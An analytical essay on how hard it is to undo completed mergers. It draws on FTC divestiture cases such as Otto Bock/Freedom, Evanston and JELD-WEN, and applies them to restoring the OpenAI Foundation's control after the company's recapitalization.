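A company that must sell part of itself to a future rival has little reason to help the rival succeed. Davidson and Licker found that sellers generally did little more than the order required. One had to provide technical assistance and sent an employee who had never worked with the equipment. Another had agreed to supply a product until the buyer could make its own, but the seller's production line broke down almost immediately after the sale and stayed down for a long time. The buyer came to suspect the breakdown was deliberate.

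Sellers also influence who the buyer is, because under the FTC's process the merging company proposes a buyer and the FTC approves or rejects it. Several buyers told FTC staff they thought the seller had picked them because it expected them to be weak. *Courting Chaos in Market Competition*, a 2026 law review article, argues that merging companies still have an obvious incentive to choose the weakest buyer that will pass the investigation, and to sell it a weak set of assets.

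The interviews showed that even large multinational companies misunderstood the businesses they were buying. Some gave up protections that the order was supposed to provide, because they thought they were getting a bargain and worried that the seller would find another buyer. Buyers also rarely complained to the FTC when things went wrong. Before the interviews, the staff had assumed that buyers would protect themselves, so a buyer's willingness to sign meant the assets were probably good enough.

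In an ordinary sale, the contract can give the seller a stake in the buyer's success, for example through royalties or payments that depend on a successful transfer of the technology. Antitrust orders usually avoid such ties because their aim is to create a rival to the seller. But some buyers need the seller's help. Of the 37 buyers in the study, 19 continued to deal with the seller after the sale. The relationship kept six of them from competing, did some harm in seven cases, and was essential to the buyer's success in the other six.

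If a court or regulator restored the OpenAI Foundation's old authority over the business, the Foundation would depend even more than it does now on the managers whose freedom it was about to restrict. The conflict would be milder than between commercial rivals, because the company and the charity share a stated mission and the charity can replace the company's directors. But managers who disliked the order could still comply slowly and do only what it strictly required.

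In response, the FTC shortened the sale deadlines in its orders, more often required companies to find a buyer before it would accept a settlement, and began using independent auditors to monitor transfers of technology. It also made more use of "crown jewel" clauses, which require a company that misses its deadline to sell something more valuable.

### The case that break-ups work

Kwoka and Valletti were much more hopeful in 2021, when they argued in *Scrambled Eggs and Paralyzed Policy* that governments and companies regularly break up integrated businesses. They were responding to companies' frequent objection that doing so is like unscrambling eggs.

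Their most impressive example is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, which split into eight companies in the 1980s after an antitrust case. The company divided up 70 million customer accounts, 24,000 buildings and a million employees within the two years allowed. They also cite the electricity industry, where most American states made utilities sell their power plants so that independent generators could compete. In Britain, the airport operator BAA had to sell three airports. When the competition authority reviewed the sales years later, it found more passengers, lower operating costs and better service.

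Companies also break themselves up voluntarily. *Scrambled Eggs* cites a survey of 86 of the hundred largest American companies, which made 2,307 acquisitions and 1,611 divestitures in the 1990s. The consultancy Bain studied about 40 large divestitures and found that they typically took 12 to 18 months and cost about 1% of revenue. Kwoka and Valletti knew of no attempt to break up a dominant company that had proved impossible to carry out. Kwoka and Valletti (2022) later noted that regulators around the world had broken up hundreds of companies in telecoms, electricity, rail and other industries.

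These examples show that large companies can be broken up, but they are weaker evidence that completed mergers can be undone. AT&T's local telephone companies served separate regions, and a power plant is physically distinct from the wires that carry its electricity. Kwoka and Valletti call such divisions fault lines, and they acknowledged in 2021 that time and deliberate integration can blur them. In another of their examples, the British telephone company BT put its network into a division with its own board but continued to own it, so this was not a full break-up.

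Voluntary spin-offs are an even less reliable guide. The company chooses what to sell and when, can cancel the sale if it seems likely to go badly, and gets a better price if the business is in good shape. A company ordered to undo a merger has none of these reasons to make the separation work.

*Scrambled Eggs* had little evidence about how remedies for completed mergers turned out. Kwoka and Valletti counted 47 American enforcement actions since 2006. Most came soon after closing, before the companies had integrated much, and only three came more than three years after the merger. The paper described three American cases in detail. In two, the FTC ordered a divestiture, and the separated businesses were still operating. From these and some British cases, Kwoka and Valletti concluded that agencies mostly succeed in reversing such mergers and restoring a good measure of competition.

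*Confronting Consummated Mergers* checked outcomes across the whole group, and the success rate fell to 56% at most. The later list of cases covers more years than the earlier one but has only one more case, so it must define an action more narrowly. The main difference, though, is that Kwoka and Valletti had moved from asking whether agencies can order a break-up to asking whether the separated business lasts.

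The two papers are compatible. In 2021, Kwoka and Valletti argued that a break-up should be judged against the realistic alternatives, which were weak rules of conduct or doing nothing. A remedy that works about half the time could still be better than either. But those odds would be a bad reason to let a doubtful merger close, and by 2026 they were arguing for relying mainly on prevention.

### Which mergers agencies challenge

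All these success rates come from the very few cases that an agency chose to bring. A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return*, a law firm's review of official figures, reports that companies notified 1,944 deals in fiscal 2025 and that only 189 of them (9.7%) received even an initial investigation. Actions against completed mergers are much rarer, with Kwoka and Valletti's 48 cases amounting to about two a year.

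The agencies' choice of which mergers to challenge could bias the results in either direction. An agency with limited staff may prefer cases with a workable remedy, such as selling a factory that the merged company still runs separately. The success rate for all harmful mergers would then be lower than the rate for those it challenged. On the other hand, the agencies may concentrate on the most damaging mergers, in which the smaller business may already be too weak to survive alone. Many cases also involve small deals, and a small business may be fragile whatever the agency does. The DOJ (2022) describes the power to challenge deals too small to require notice, which have often already closed, as an important part of American merger control.

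Economists who study how mergers affect prices face a similar problem, because they can observe only the mergers that agencies allowed. Stillerman, Bhattacharya and Illanes collected essentially all large mergers in American consumer packaged goods and matched them to the agencies' enforcement actions to estimate how the agencies choose. This would be much harder for remedies after closing, because there are about two cases a year, spread across many industries.

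Agencies also choose the remedy, and those that waited longer more often settled for rules of conduct instead of divestiture. Some of the most integrated companies therefore probably never had to sell anything, and the late divestitures that did happen would have been the more promising ones. Late divestitures still failed more often, so the data probably understate how much harder separation becomes with time.

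The success rate for cases that agencies selected could be too optimistic a guide for AI companies. Agencies could choose mergers that looked easy to reverse, but an attorney general who wanted to restore OpenAI's old structure would have to take the company as it was, including its contracts with Microsoft and its new shareholders. A recapitalization also differs from a merger, which further limits the comparison.

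## Why does integration make separation harder?

A merger takes legal effect on one day, but the two businesses combine over months or years. They close duplicate offices, reassign staff, merge computer systems and move customers to a shared range of products. Each step usually saves the merged company money, but it also makes a later separation more expensive or leaves less worth separating.

How hard a merger is to undo seems to depend more on how far the businesses have combined than on how many years have passed. A court ordered an American door manufacturer to sell a factory it had bought six years earlier, but the FTC decided that a seven-year-old hospital merger was too risky to undo.

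### How two businesses become one

Merged companies often consolidate their buildings first, because keeping two head offices or two half-empty factories is an obvious waste. A court can transfer the acquired firm's factory to a new owner if it is still open. If the company has closed it, the new owner has to build or rent another and may have nothing to sell in the meantime.

People are harder to replace than buildings, partly because they know things that nobody has written down. The chief executive of Freedom Innovations, an American maker of artificial limbs, testified that some of its employees had "historical knowledge about how to do things maybe more quickly" than the written instructions. An order can forbid the seller to obstruct a buyer who wants to hire such people, but it cannot make them accept the job, and those who have spent three years at the parent company may prefer to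 stay.

Once engineers have used one firm's patents in the other's products, both firms need those patents after a separation, so one must license them from the other. Information can't be handed back. A parent company that has read its former rival's product plans will still know them after selling the business.

Customers also move to the parent's product during integration. The merged company may stop selling one of two similar products or offer a discount for switching. A divestiture order can transfer contracts, but customers who have learned to use the parent's product have little reason to go back.

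Finally, the acquired firm loses functions it would need to operate independently. It no longer needs its own finance department, lawyers or sales force, because the parent provides them. After a separation, it may still make an excellent product but be unable to bill customers for it.

These losses can leave a company unable to survive alone, even if it keeps most of its customers, because many of its costs don't fall when its sales do. Suppose a maker of hearing aids has sales of $100 million a year and keeps 40 cents of each dollar after paying for parts and labor. It spends $25 million on offices, research and administration, which leaves a profit of $15 million. A larger rival buys it, closes its offices and moves a quarter of its customers to the rival's own brand. If a court then separates the two, the smaller company has $30 million left after parts and labor and must again spend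 $25 million on overheads, so its profit falls to $5 million. If 40% of the customers have moved, it loses $1 million a year. In either case, it also has to pay to set up its offices again.

The committee that represents business at the OECD argued that breaking up a merger becomes "near impossible" after a significant period because the firms are so integrated, according to the OECD's *Summary of the discussion of the Roundtable on Disentangling Consummated Mergers* (2022). The economist Aviv Nevo replied that a break-up is probably more feasible than business suggests, but very difficult for the managers who have to carry it out. He thought the threat of a break-up might work better than an actual one.

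### How a hold-separate agreement works

The simplest way to keep a merger reversible is to stop the businesses from combining. In a hold-separate agreement, the buyer promises to run the acquired business independently while an agency or court decides whether the merger was legal. The buyer still owns the business but must not integrate it further or let its assets run down. If the buyer refuses, American agencies can ask a court to impose similar terms.

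Freedom Innovations is a good example because its buyer had already begun to integrate it. The buyer, the German company Otto Bock, was the leading US seller of microprocessor knees, artificial knees in which a small computer adjusts the resistance as the wearer walks. In September 2017, it bought Freedom, one of its main competitors. Otto Bock did not have to report the purchase in advance (FTC, 2019), but FTC staff started investigating almost immediately after it closed.

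The FTC (2018) described the next three months in its trial lawyers' summary of the evidence. The summary is one side's case, but it draws heavily on testimony from the two companies. Freedom's chief executive had resigned three days before closing, after learning that Otto Bock would not keep him. Freedom then shared its business plans with Otto Bock, its former rival. According to the FTC's lawyers, Otto Bock also halted the launch of a new Freedom knee planned for October 2017, and its executives tried to influence Freedom's prices. The companies held a joint sales workshop in November. They stopped integrating in early December, shortly after FTC lawyers questioned an Otto Bock vice president.

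Otto Bock signed the hold-separate agreement on December 19, a day before the FTC filed its complaint. The agreement required Otto Bock to keep Freedom separate and viable, and to restore any employees, products, locations or operations it had already moved or combined. Otto Bock also had to give Freedom cash, legal help and help with distribution abroad.

Two people made the arrangement work from day to day. Maynard Carkhuff, Freedom's chairman, became manager of the separate business. Joe Martin, its former chief operating officer, became the monitor and wrote periodic reports to the FTC. A member of the FTC's compliance staff met both men regularly to discuss problems and check whether Otto Bock had dealt with them. The United States told the OECD that a monitor should know the business and industry well and have no conflict of interest. Both men knew the business, but Otto Bock had appointed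 them.

Britain can act more aggressively. According to the OECD, the CMA usually imposes a hold-separate order when it opens an investigation of a completed merger. It can also order companies to undo integration, and can fine those that disobey up to 5% of their turnover. The CMA normally has four months after a merger becomes public to decide whether to investigate in depth, and an in-depth investigation takes up to 24 weeks. A British business may therefore have to wait about nine months for a decision. American agencies have no such deadlines. Freedom waited almost two years for the FTC's final decision and another year for a new owner.

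### What the agreement did not prevent

The agreement kept Freedom intact enough to sell but did not stop it from losing staff. Carkhuff testified in July 2018 that the company, which had employed about 150 people, had lost 32 employees since the merger. Some would have left anyway, but he said others were worried about their jobs. Seven positions were vacant, including a regional sales manager's.

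Customers were worried too. Clinics asked whether Freedom would still exist to honor its warranties, and its salespeople spent time reassuring them instead of selling. The effect on sales is less clear. One Freedom executive testified that sales of its main knee continued to grow after the merger, while another said American sales were fairly flat in 2018, mostly because an important sales manager had left.

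Otto Bock argued at trial that its compliance with the agreement showed the merger had done no harm. The FTC's commissioners disagreed, because a company that owns its rival has less reason to compete with it, even if someone else manages the rival. They also found that in the three months before the agreement, managers had told the two sales teams that the companies were "aligned in our messaging". Although the agreement could stop further coordination, it couldn't restore the competition customers had lost in those months.

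Otto Bock had negotiated a sale of only Freedom's knee business to Proteor, a French maker of artificial limbs. In May 2019, the FTC's administrative law judge ruled that Freedom's buyer would also need products such as artificial feet. An artificial knee needs a foot, and selling the two together may have helped Freedom sell its knees. The commissioners agreed that November and ordered Otto Bock to sell Freedom's entire business, with possible exceptions for some feet. They concluded that a narrower sale would not restore the lost competition, even if it brought market shares close to their old levels.

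Proteor spent more than two years examining Freedom's business. Otto Bock's *Application for Approval of Divestiture of the Freedom Assets* listed what would move: patents, staff, distribution contracts, research projects and American manufacturing facilities. The companies still needed several continuing agreements. Otto Bock would license back some of the patents it was selling and provide services to Proteor during the transition. Other agreements covered manufacturing and a sublease for one floor of Freedom's headquarters. By then, the chief executive of Proteor's American business knew Freedom well, having run Otto Bock in North America at the time of the merger and attended meetings about integrating Freedom.

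The FTC approved the sale in December 2020. Otto Bock kept some of the prosthetic feet, according to its *Positive Future for Freedom Innovations Set*, and Proteor took the knee business and several foot and ankle products.

The sale looks like a success so far. When Otto Bock bought Freedom, Freedom was developing a more advanced knee, the Quattro. Proteor brought the Quattro to market, and Hanger Clinic's *Featured Technology* describes it as the first new microprocessor knee in more than five years. In July 2026, PROTEOR (2026) launched a successor with a processor ten times as fast. The business has therefore kept developing products, which is better evidence that the sale restored competition than survival alone would be. But neither launch shows whether clinics pay less than they would have under Otto Bock, so we can't conclude that competition fully recovered.

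### ProMedica: a separate hospital that later closed

The FTC acted even earlier against ProMedica, a hospital system in Toledo, Ohio. Before its merger with St. Luke's, a nearby hospital, closed in August 2010, ProMedica agreed to hold St. Luke's separate. The agreement prevented ProMedica from ending St. Luke's contracts with insurers, moving its medical services elsewhere or dismissing its employees without cause, which are some of the main ways a hospital loses its independence.

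The FTC challenged the merger in January 2011, and a federal court extended the agreement until the case ended. An administrative law judge then ordered ProMedica to give up St. Luke's. The FTC's commissioners upheld the decision in 2012, as did a federal appeals court in 2014. St. Luke's became independent again in July 2016, almost six years after the merger.

St. Luke's was independent only briefly before it joined McLaren, a Michigan hospital system, in 2020. McLaren closed it in 2023. The hold-separate agreement had served its purpose, because St. Luke's was still a working hospital when it was separated from ProMedica. But it had been losing money before it joined ProMedica, which was one reason it wanted a partner. Six years of uncertainty may have weakened it further, though the closure could equally have resulted from its existing problems or the pandemic.

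Agencies can sometimes win a divestiture without a hold-separate agreement if they act quickly. An Idaho hospital system bought a medical practice on the last day of 2012, and the FTC and the state sued less than three months later. The United States told the OECD that the court rejected the hospital system's proposed rules of conduct and ordered it to divest the whole practice. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2015.

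A hold-separate agreement also can't stop the market from changing. Nestlé's purchase of the Brazilian chocolate maker Garoto was still in dispute in 2022, after more than 16 years of litigation. Brazil's competition authority had at first required the companies to operate separately. When it later negotiated a partial sale, it had to study the chocolate market again to see whether its original concerns still applied.

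### Evanston: too integrated to separate

Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, which ran two hospitals north of Chicago, merged with nearby Highland Park Hospital in January 2000. The FTC did not file a complaint until February 2004, and no hold-separate agreement kept the hospitals apart in the meantime. Evanston introduced heart surgery at Highland Park, moved its patients' records into a shared electronic system and ran the three hospitals as one organization.

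The FTC's administrative law judge ruled in 2005 that the merger was illegal and ordered Evanston to sell Highland Park. In August 2007, the commissioners agreed that the merger had allowed Evanston to raise its prices substantially, but they reversed the order to sell. They wrote that separating the hospitals after seven years would be costly and could put improvements in patient care at risk. They stressed that they would normally prefer divestiture.

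The FTC ordered Evanston to set up two negotiating teams instead of selling Highland Park. One team would represent Highland Park and the other Evanston's other two hospitals, so that insurers could bargain with each separately. Separate teams could make the hospitals bargain more independently, but most of the incentive to raise prices remained because the profits still went to the same owner. Suppose an insurer drops Highland Park from its network, and a third of the affected patients go to Evanston's other hospitals. An independent Highland Park would lose all the revenue from those patients, but the merged company would lose only about two-thirds of it. The merged company therefore risks less by demanding a higher price.

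Highland Park never became independent again. Evanston renamed itself NorthShore and later merged with another hospital system to form Endeavor Health, which still owns Highland Park.

Separating the hospitals may still have been possible. The judge and the commissioners considered the same merger and the same integration, and the judge thought a sale was worth the risk. But integration had made a sale more expensive and uncertain, and the commissioners were unwilling to let patients bear the consequences. Delay commonly protects a merger this way, because the company only has to prove that separation might do more harm than good.

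Integration at Evanston also brought improvements. Patients at Highland Park benefited from some of the changes, and separating the hospitals might have taken those benefits away. The commissioners had to weigh that potential loss against the higher prices, and it grew the longer the hospitals worked together.

### JELD-WEN: a late sale of a separate factory

The JELD-WEN case shows that a late divestiture is possible if the acquired business is still physically distinct. In October 2012, the door manufacturer JELD-WEN bought CraftMaster, a rival with a factory in Towanda, Pennsylvania. Both companies made doorskins, the molded panels that form the front and back of many interior doors, and the only other major American supplier was Masonite. The Department of Justice reviewed the purchase and did not challenge it.

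Steves and Sons, a Texas door maker that bought doorskins from JELD-WEN, sued the supplier in 2016, complaining of higher prices and poorer quality. A jury found in favor of Steves in February 2018, and that October a federal court in Virginia ordered JELD-WEN to sell the Towanda factory. An appeals court upheld the order in *Steves and Sons v. JELD-WEN* in February 2021. JELD-WEN completed the sale to Woodgrain, a wood products company, in January 2025.

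Towanda was easier to separate than Highland Park, even though JELD-WEN had run it for more than 12 years when it sold the factory and Evanston had owned Highland Park for only about seven and a half when the FTC canceled the hospital's sale. Towanda was a single factory with its own machines and workforce, so a new owner did not have to work out which parts of a shared organization came with it. It also made a product that other door companies needed.

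Most of the delay had little to do with separating the factory. Nearly four years passed before Steves sued. The court then took more than two years to order a sale, the appeal took more than two years, and finding a buyer and completing the sale took almost four.

A new owner could not simply recreate the market of 2012. Before the merger, all three doorskin suppliers also made doors. The special master, an official the court appointed to supervise the sale, recommended excluding one bidder because its purchase could have harmed competition in the market at the time of the sale. The Department of Justice agreed that he should consider current conditions, including the damage the merger had already done. It added that when an illegal merger is many years old, a court may need to do more than order a sale.

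The four cases are too few to measure the effect of integration, but they suggest that the remedies a court or agency will consider depend partly on how separate the business remains.

| Merger | Closed | Integration by the time of the decision | Remedy | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto Bock and Freedom | September 2017 | Three months of early integration, then held separate | Sale ordered in 2019 | Sold in 2020; the buyer launched new knees |
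| ProMedica and St. Luke's | August 2010 | Held separate from the start | Separation ordered by a judge in 2011, upheld in 2012 | Independent in 2016; joined another system in 2020; closed in 2023 |
| Evanston and Highland Park | January 2000 | Seven years as one organization | Separate negotiating teams ordered in 2007 | Still under common ownership |
| JELD-WEN and CraftMaster | October 2012 | Six years under one owner, but the factory was still distinct | Sale of the factory ordered in 2018 | Sold in 2025 |

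A company that expects a challenge therefore has a reason to integrate quickly. It may also have ordinary business reasons, since the savings from a merger often depend on combining the businesses. Outsiders will struggle to distinguish these motives, which is another advantage of stopping integration while a case is open.

### Instagram and WhatsApp

Meta, then called Facebook, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue when Meta bought it. Meta moved the app from Amazon's servers to Meta's own data centers and sold Instagram ads through Facebook's advertising system. The founders of both apps had left by the end of 2018.

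Besides its app and its users' accounts, an independent Instagram would therefore need computing capacity, engineers who could run the service without Meta's internal tools, and a way to sell advertising. It would also need user data to make that advertising valuable, and some of that data comes from Meta's other services. Unlike the hearing aid company in the earlier example, Instagram never had most of these on its present scale, so a court could not restore them.

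Some technical links are easier to undo. In 2020, Meta began letting Instagram and Messenger users message each other, and it removed the feature in 2023. Links that users can see may be simple to remove, but the data centers and advertising systems behind them could take years to separate.

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 and asked for a break-up. It accused the company of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning services people use mainly to keep up with friends and family. After a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025.

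The FTC lost its case against Meta on liability. *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals* (Rosner and Jacobson, 2025) explains that the judge found the agency had failed to prove that personal social networking was a separate market, or that Meta currently had a monopoly. He counted YouTube and TikTok among Meta's competitors, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). Because he found no violation, he never had to decide whether Instagram and WhatsApp could be separated from Meta, so the case is poor evidence that integrated technology companies are impossible to break up.

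Time may have hurt the FTC in another way, by letting the market change. TikTok was not available in the United States under that name when Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp, but it was one of Meta's main competitors by the time of the trial. On appeal, the FTC argues that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). If the judge was right to consider a later date, a company can escape a break-up because its market changes during the litigation, even if its businesses would be easy to separate.

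Meta responds that people now use its apps differently. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes the company's claim that friends' posts make up less than 15% of what users see in Facebook's feed and 5% on Instagram. Those figures support the judge's view that Meta competes with video services. They also show how difficult it would be to restore the competition of 2012, when an independent Instagram would have competed with Facebook mainly in sharing photos with friends.

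In 2012, the FTC decided not to challenge Meta's purchase of Instagram. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026), which supports Meta, treats that decision as approval and accuses the agency of "regulator's remorse", although American agencies do not formally approve mergers. But Meta had spent eight years building Instagram into its business by the time the FTC sued.

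The FTC appealed in January 2026, and more than two dozen state attorneys general backed the appeal in June. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that in October the agency was still urging the federal appeals court in Washington to reinstate its case against Meta. Even if the FTC wins the appeal, it would still have to prove that Meta broke the law and then persuade a court to order a separation. Meta has already owned Instagram for 14 years and WhatsApp for 12.

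## What would have to be separated at an AI company?

Restoring OpenAI's old structure would leave it one company with the same models, whereas splitting Instagram from Meta would mean dividing data centers, engineers and an advertising system. Lawyers could write the charity's old powers back into the company's certificate of incorporation within days. The harder part would be changing the contracts, shareholdings and personal ties that have formed around the new structure. Many of them involve outsiders who would have to agree to a change, or would want money for it.

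### Microsoft's stake, license and revenue share

Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, uses its technology under license and sells it computing power. By June 2026 it had invested $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion, according to 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion when the recapitalization closed, according to a company statement republished by invest24. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* still put the stake at 27% in April 2026, but OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March would have cut it to about 23% if all the money bought new shares and Microsoft bought none.

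Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement on April 27, 2026. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published, its license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. Quartz (2026) reports that the share is 20%, and Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* puts the total at $38 billion. If only payments under the new agreement count toward that total, OpenAI will reach it after $190 billion of revenue.

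OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on whether it has built AGI. The charity's old right to govern AGI could bind Microsoft only if Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI treated AGI differently from other technology. The companies have been removing such provisions, so anyone who wanted to restore the right would have to negotiate them back in.

The amendment is also encouraging because Microsoft was willing to trade away important rights. Six months after the recapitalization, it gave up exclusivity and accepted a cap on its revenue share. In return, it stopped paying OpenAI and no longer risks losing income if OpenAI reaches AGI. Microsoft might also agree to exclude AGI from its license, although it would presumably want more in return as OpenAI's models improve.

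No payment could undo what Microsoft has already learned. Microsoft told investors in 2026 that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to lower its costs and test its products. Its two examples, both from its Copilot assistant, were a multi-step search method and a research tool that adjusts its reasoning to the difficulty of the request. If the license ended, Microsoft's engineers would still know how they built those features. Otto Bock was in a similar position once it had seen Freedom's business plans.

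Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. It earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, more than half of its AI revenue according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports another $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Microsoft would therefore have a lot to lose if the charity got its old powers back and used them to slow OpenAI down. It has also already booked a profit on the new structure. Its *Form 10-K* (2026) records $6.5 billion of net gains from OpenAI for the year, mainly an accounting gain from the recapitalization.

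### Computing contracts and investors who are also suppliers

*Microsoft Secures $250B Azure Commitments While Oracle Lands $300B AI Cloud Deal*, an item from an investment news feed, reports that OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, another cloud company, on top of its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft. Amazon had been selling OpenAI computing power since November 2025, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest as well. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and that OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, roughly the output of two nuclear reactors. Amazon also became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, has also invested in OpenAI.

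These contracts leave the Foundation's legal rights intact, but long purchase commitments make those rights more expensive to use. Suppose a company earns $40 billion a year and owes its suppliers a fixed $30 billion. The charity that controls it delays a new model for safety reasons, and revenue falls to $28 billion. The company can no longer pay its suppliers in full, let alone its staff. If it could have cut its computing in line with its revenue, it would have owed $21 billion and had $7 billion left. The charity has the same legal power in both cases, but using it in the first might bankrupt the company. OpenAI's position depends on how much computing it could cancel or resell, which it has not made public.

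Investors who are also suppliers have more ways to resist a reversal than ordinary shareholders, who can sue or sell their shares. Amazon could also raise its prices at contract renewal or give scarce chips to OpenAI's competitors, including Anthropic, in which it is already a large investor. Competition between suppliers limits this threat, and OpenAI can now move between clouds more easily than it could in 2025. But that flexibility also means more companies have a reason to care how OpenAI is run.

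### Staff and directors

Before the recapitalization, OpenAI's employees held capped claims on its profits. They now hold ordinary shares. Restoring the cap would remove their largest possible gains, and those who objected could leave for another AI company. Even a court with the power to cancel contracts couldn't make researchers stay. Freedom lost staff after its merger even though nobody had threatened their pay. In 2023, OpenAI's employees opposed the charity's dismissal of Altman and won. Uncapped shares give them a stronger financial reason to oppose the charity again.

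Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, where they appear to fill every seat. For the Foundation to have a majority of six directors with no seat at the company, four of those nine would have to leave the company's board or give up their Foundation seats to newcomers from outside it.

The overlap between the two boards is one of the easier connections to undo. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, so it could replace four of them without asking investors. But the nine directors who sit on both boards have most of the votes on whether to do it. The overlap also has an advantage, because directors who attend the company's board meetings learn things about the business that outsiders would have to ask for. Separating the boards would make the Foundation more independent but, at first, less well informed.

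### Where the merger comparison holds

Control rights lack most of the features that make a merger hard to undo. The right to appoint directors, which the Foundation still holds through its Class N stock, is not physically tied to a factory or a computer system. A court returning a similar right would not need to find a buyer, and weak buyers were one of the main problems in the FTC's divestitures. The company would also stay whole, so it would not have to survive on its own with fewer customers. Kwoka and Valletti's failure rate for divested assets is therefore a poor forecast of what would happen to OpenAI.

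However, restoring a control right is easier to undo than divesting a business. JELD-WEN can't take back the factory it sold to Woodgrain. A charity that regains a right over a company still faces the same managers and investors, who have the same reasons to want the right gone, and a second charter amendment could remove it again. Someone would have to keep monitoring the company, which is the usual drawback of conduct remedies.

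The rest of OpenAI's old structure looks more like merged assets. The table takes the main features of that structure in turn.

| Old feature | What would have to change | Who else would be affected | Closest equivalent in a merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission comes first in every decision | The certificate of incorporation | Shareholders, whose interests directors now weigh | None |
| The charity's board runs the business | The certificate and bylaws | Managers and the company's board | Finding managers for a separated business |
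| The charity governs AGI | The certificate and Microsoft's license | Microsoft, and possibly Amazon | Patents and know-how that both firms use |
| Investors' profits have a cap | The share terms | Investors and staff | Assets that a third party has since bought |

Profit caps are the clearest case. Suppose an early employee of an AI company receives uncapped shares and sells them to a pension fund for $5 million. Two years later, a court restores the cap and the shares fall to $3 million. The pension fund loses $2 million, while the employee who gained from the cap's removal keeps the $5 million. Each resale makes the gains harder to recover, much as Freedom would have found it harder to win back customers once they had switched to Otto Bock's knees.

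As with mergers, how hard a change is to reverse depends less on how many years have passed than on what happened in them. In the first six months after its recapitalization, OpenAI signed its deals with Amazon, raised $122 billion and rewrote its agreement with Microsoft. A stock market listing would be a bigger step, because OpenAI's shares would then trade daily among people it has never dealt with. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Altman called September 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public". Until OpenAI lists, anyone negotiating a reversal at least faces a limited group of shareholders.

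The merger record therefore probably overstates how hard it would be to restore the charity's legal control. It may well understate how hard it would be to make that control effective, because a legal right, unlike a divested factory, doesn't come with people who know how to use it.

### Why a restored right might change little

A control right has an effect only if its holder learns about a problem, is willing to overrule management and can withstand the consequences. Suppose Lantern, the imaginary charity that regained the right to appoint an AI company's directors, hears about half of the company's serious problems in time. Its directors are willing to act on 40% of those, and the company could withstand the consequences in 60% of the cases where they are willing. Lantern then steps in on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12% of serious problems.

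Getting the legal right back raised that figure from zero to 12%. If Lantern hires enough staff to hear about every problem, the figure rises to 24%. If its directors are also willing to act twice as often, it rises to 48%. The numbers are invented, and in practice the three factors affect one another, because well-informed directors are probably more willing to act. But when the factors multiply, a severe weakness in any one keeps the figure low even if the others are strong.

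The OpenAI Foundation's position is strongest on safety. Its safety committee has formally requested delays twice, which is better evidence of working control than anything in the certificate of incorporation. But managers prepare most of what a board sees, so a committee that relies on board papers may never hear about a test that worried an engineer if a manager left it out.

Restoring the old rule that the mission comes first in ordinary business decisions would add a legal duty for directors without changing who they are or what they know. Nine people who had approved a contract as directors of the company would find it hard to object to it as directors of the charity. The Foundation's shares and warrant would also give directors, even those with no seat at the company, a financial reason to hesitate to object.

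The Foundation could fix some of this itself, without a court order or investor vote. If the share terms allow it, the Foundation could sell one-thousandth of its roughly $140 billion of shares and raise about $140 million, enough to employ a large team of engineers, accountants and lawyers who answer only to the Foundation. The team would still need access to the company's systems and staff, but the California agreement already gives the Foundation a basis for requesting it.

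### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind never had a governance right that could be restored. Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014, and the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy. They wanted a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it.

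DeepMind was asking for control over an asset that Google had already paid for, and it depended on Google for money and computing power. OpenAI's Foundation is much better placed, because it held formal control throughout and investors valued its consent. The timing of a commitment seems to matter a great deal, because a laboratory can demand a binding structure as a condition of selling itself but can only ask for one after the sale.

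Separating DeepMind has also become harder. In April 2023, Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and the merged group now develops the Gemini models that Google uses across its products. A regulator who wanted an independent DeepMind today would have to decide which researchers, computers and models belonged to it. That would be much more like separating Evanston's hospitals than amending a charter.

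Elon Musk's xAI had a weak structural commitment. He founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024. xAI combined with Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business in February 2026.

In principle, xAI could become a benefit corporation again by amending its charter. But after two mergers it is a subsidiary of SpaceX, which would be its controlling shareholder and quite possibly its only one. Under a rule like Delaware's, which lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit, there might then be nobody outside SpaceX who could enforce the commitment. Making all of SpaceX a benefit corporation would avoid this, but it would also bind a rocket and satellite business that never made the commitment.

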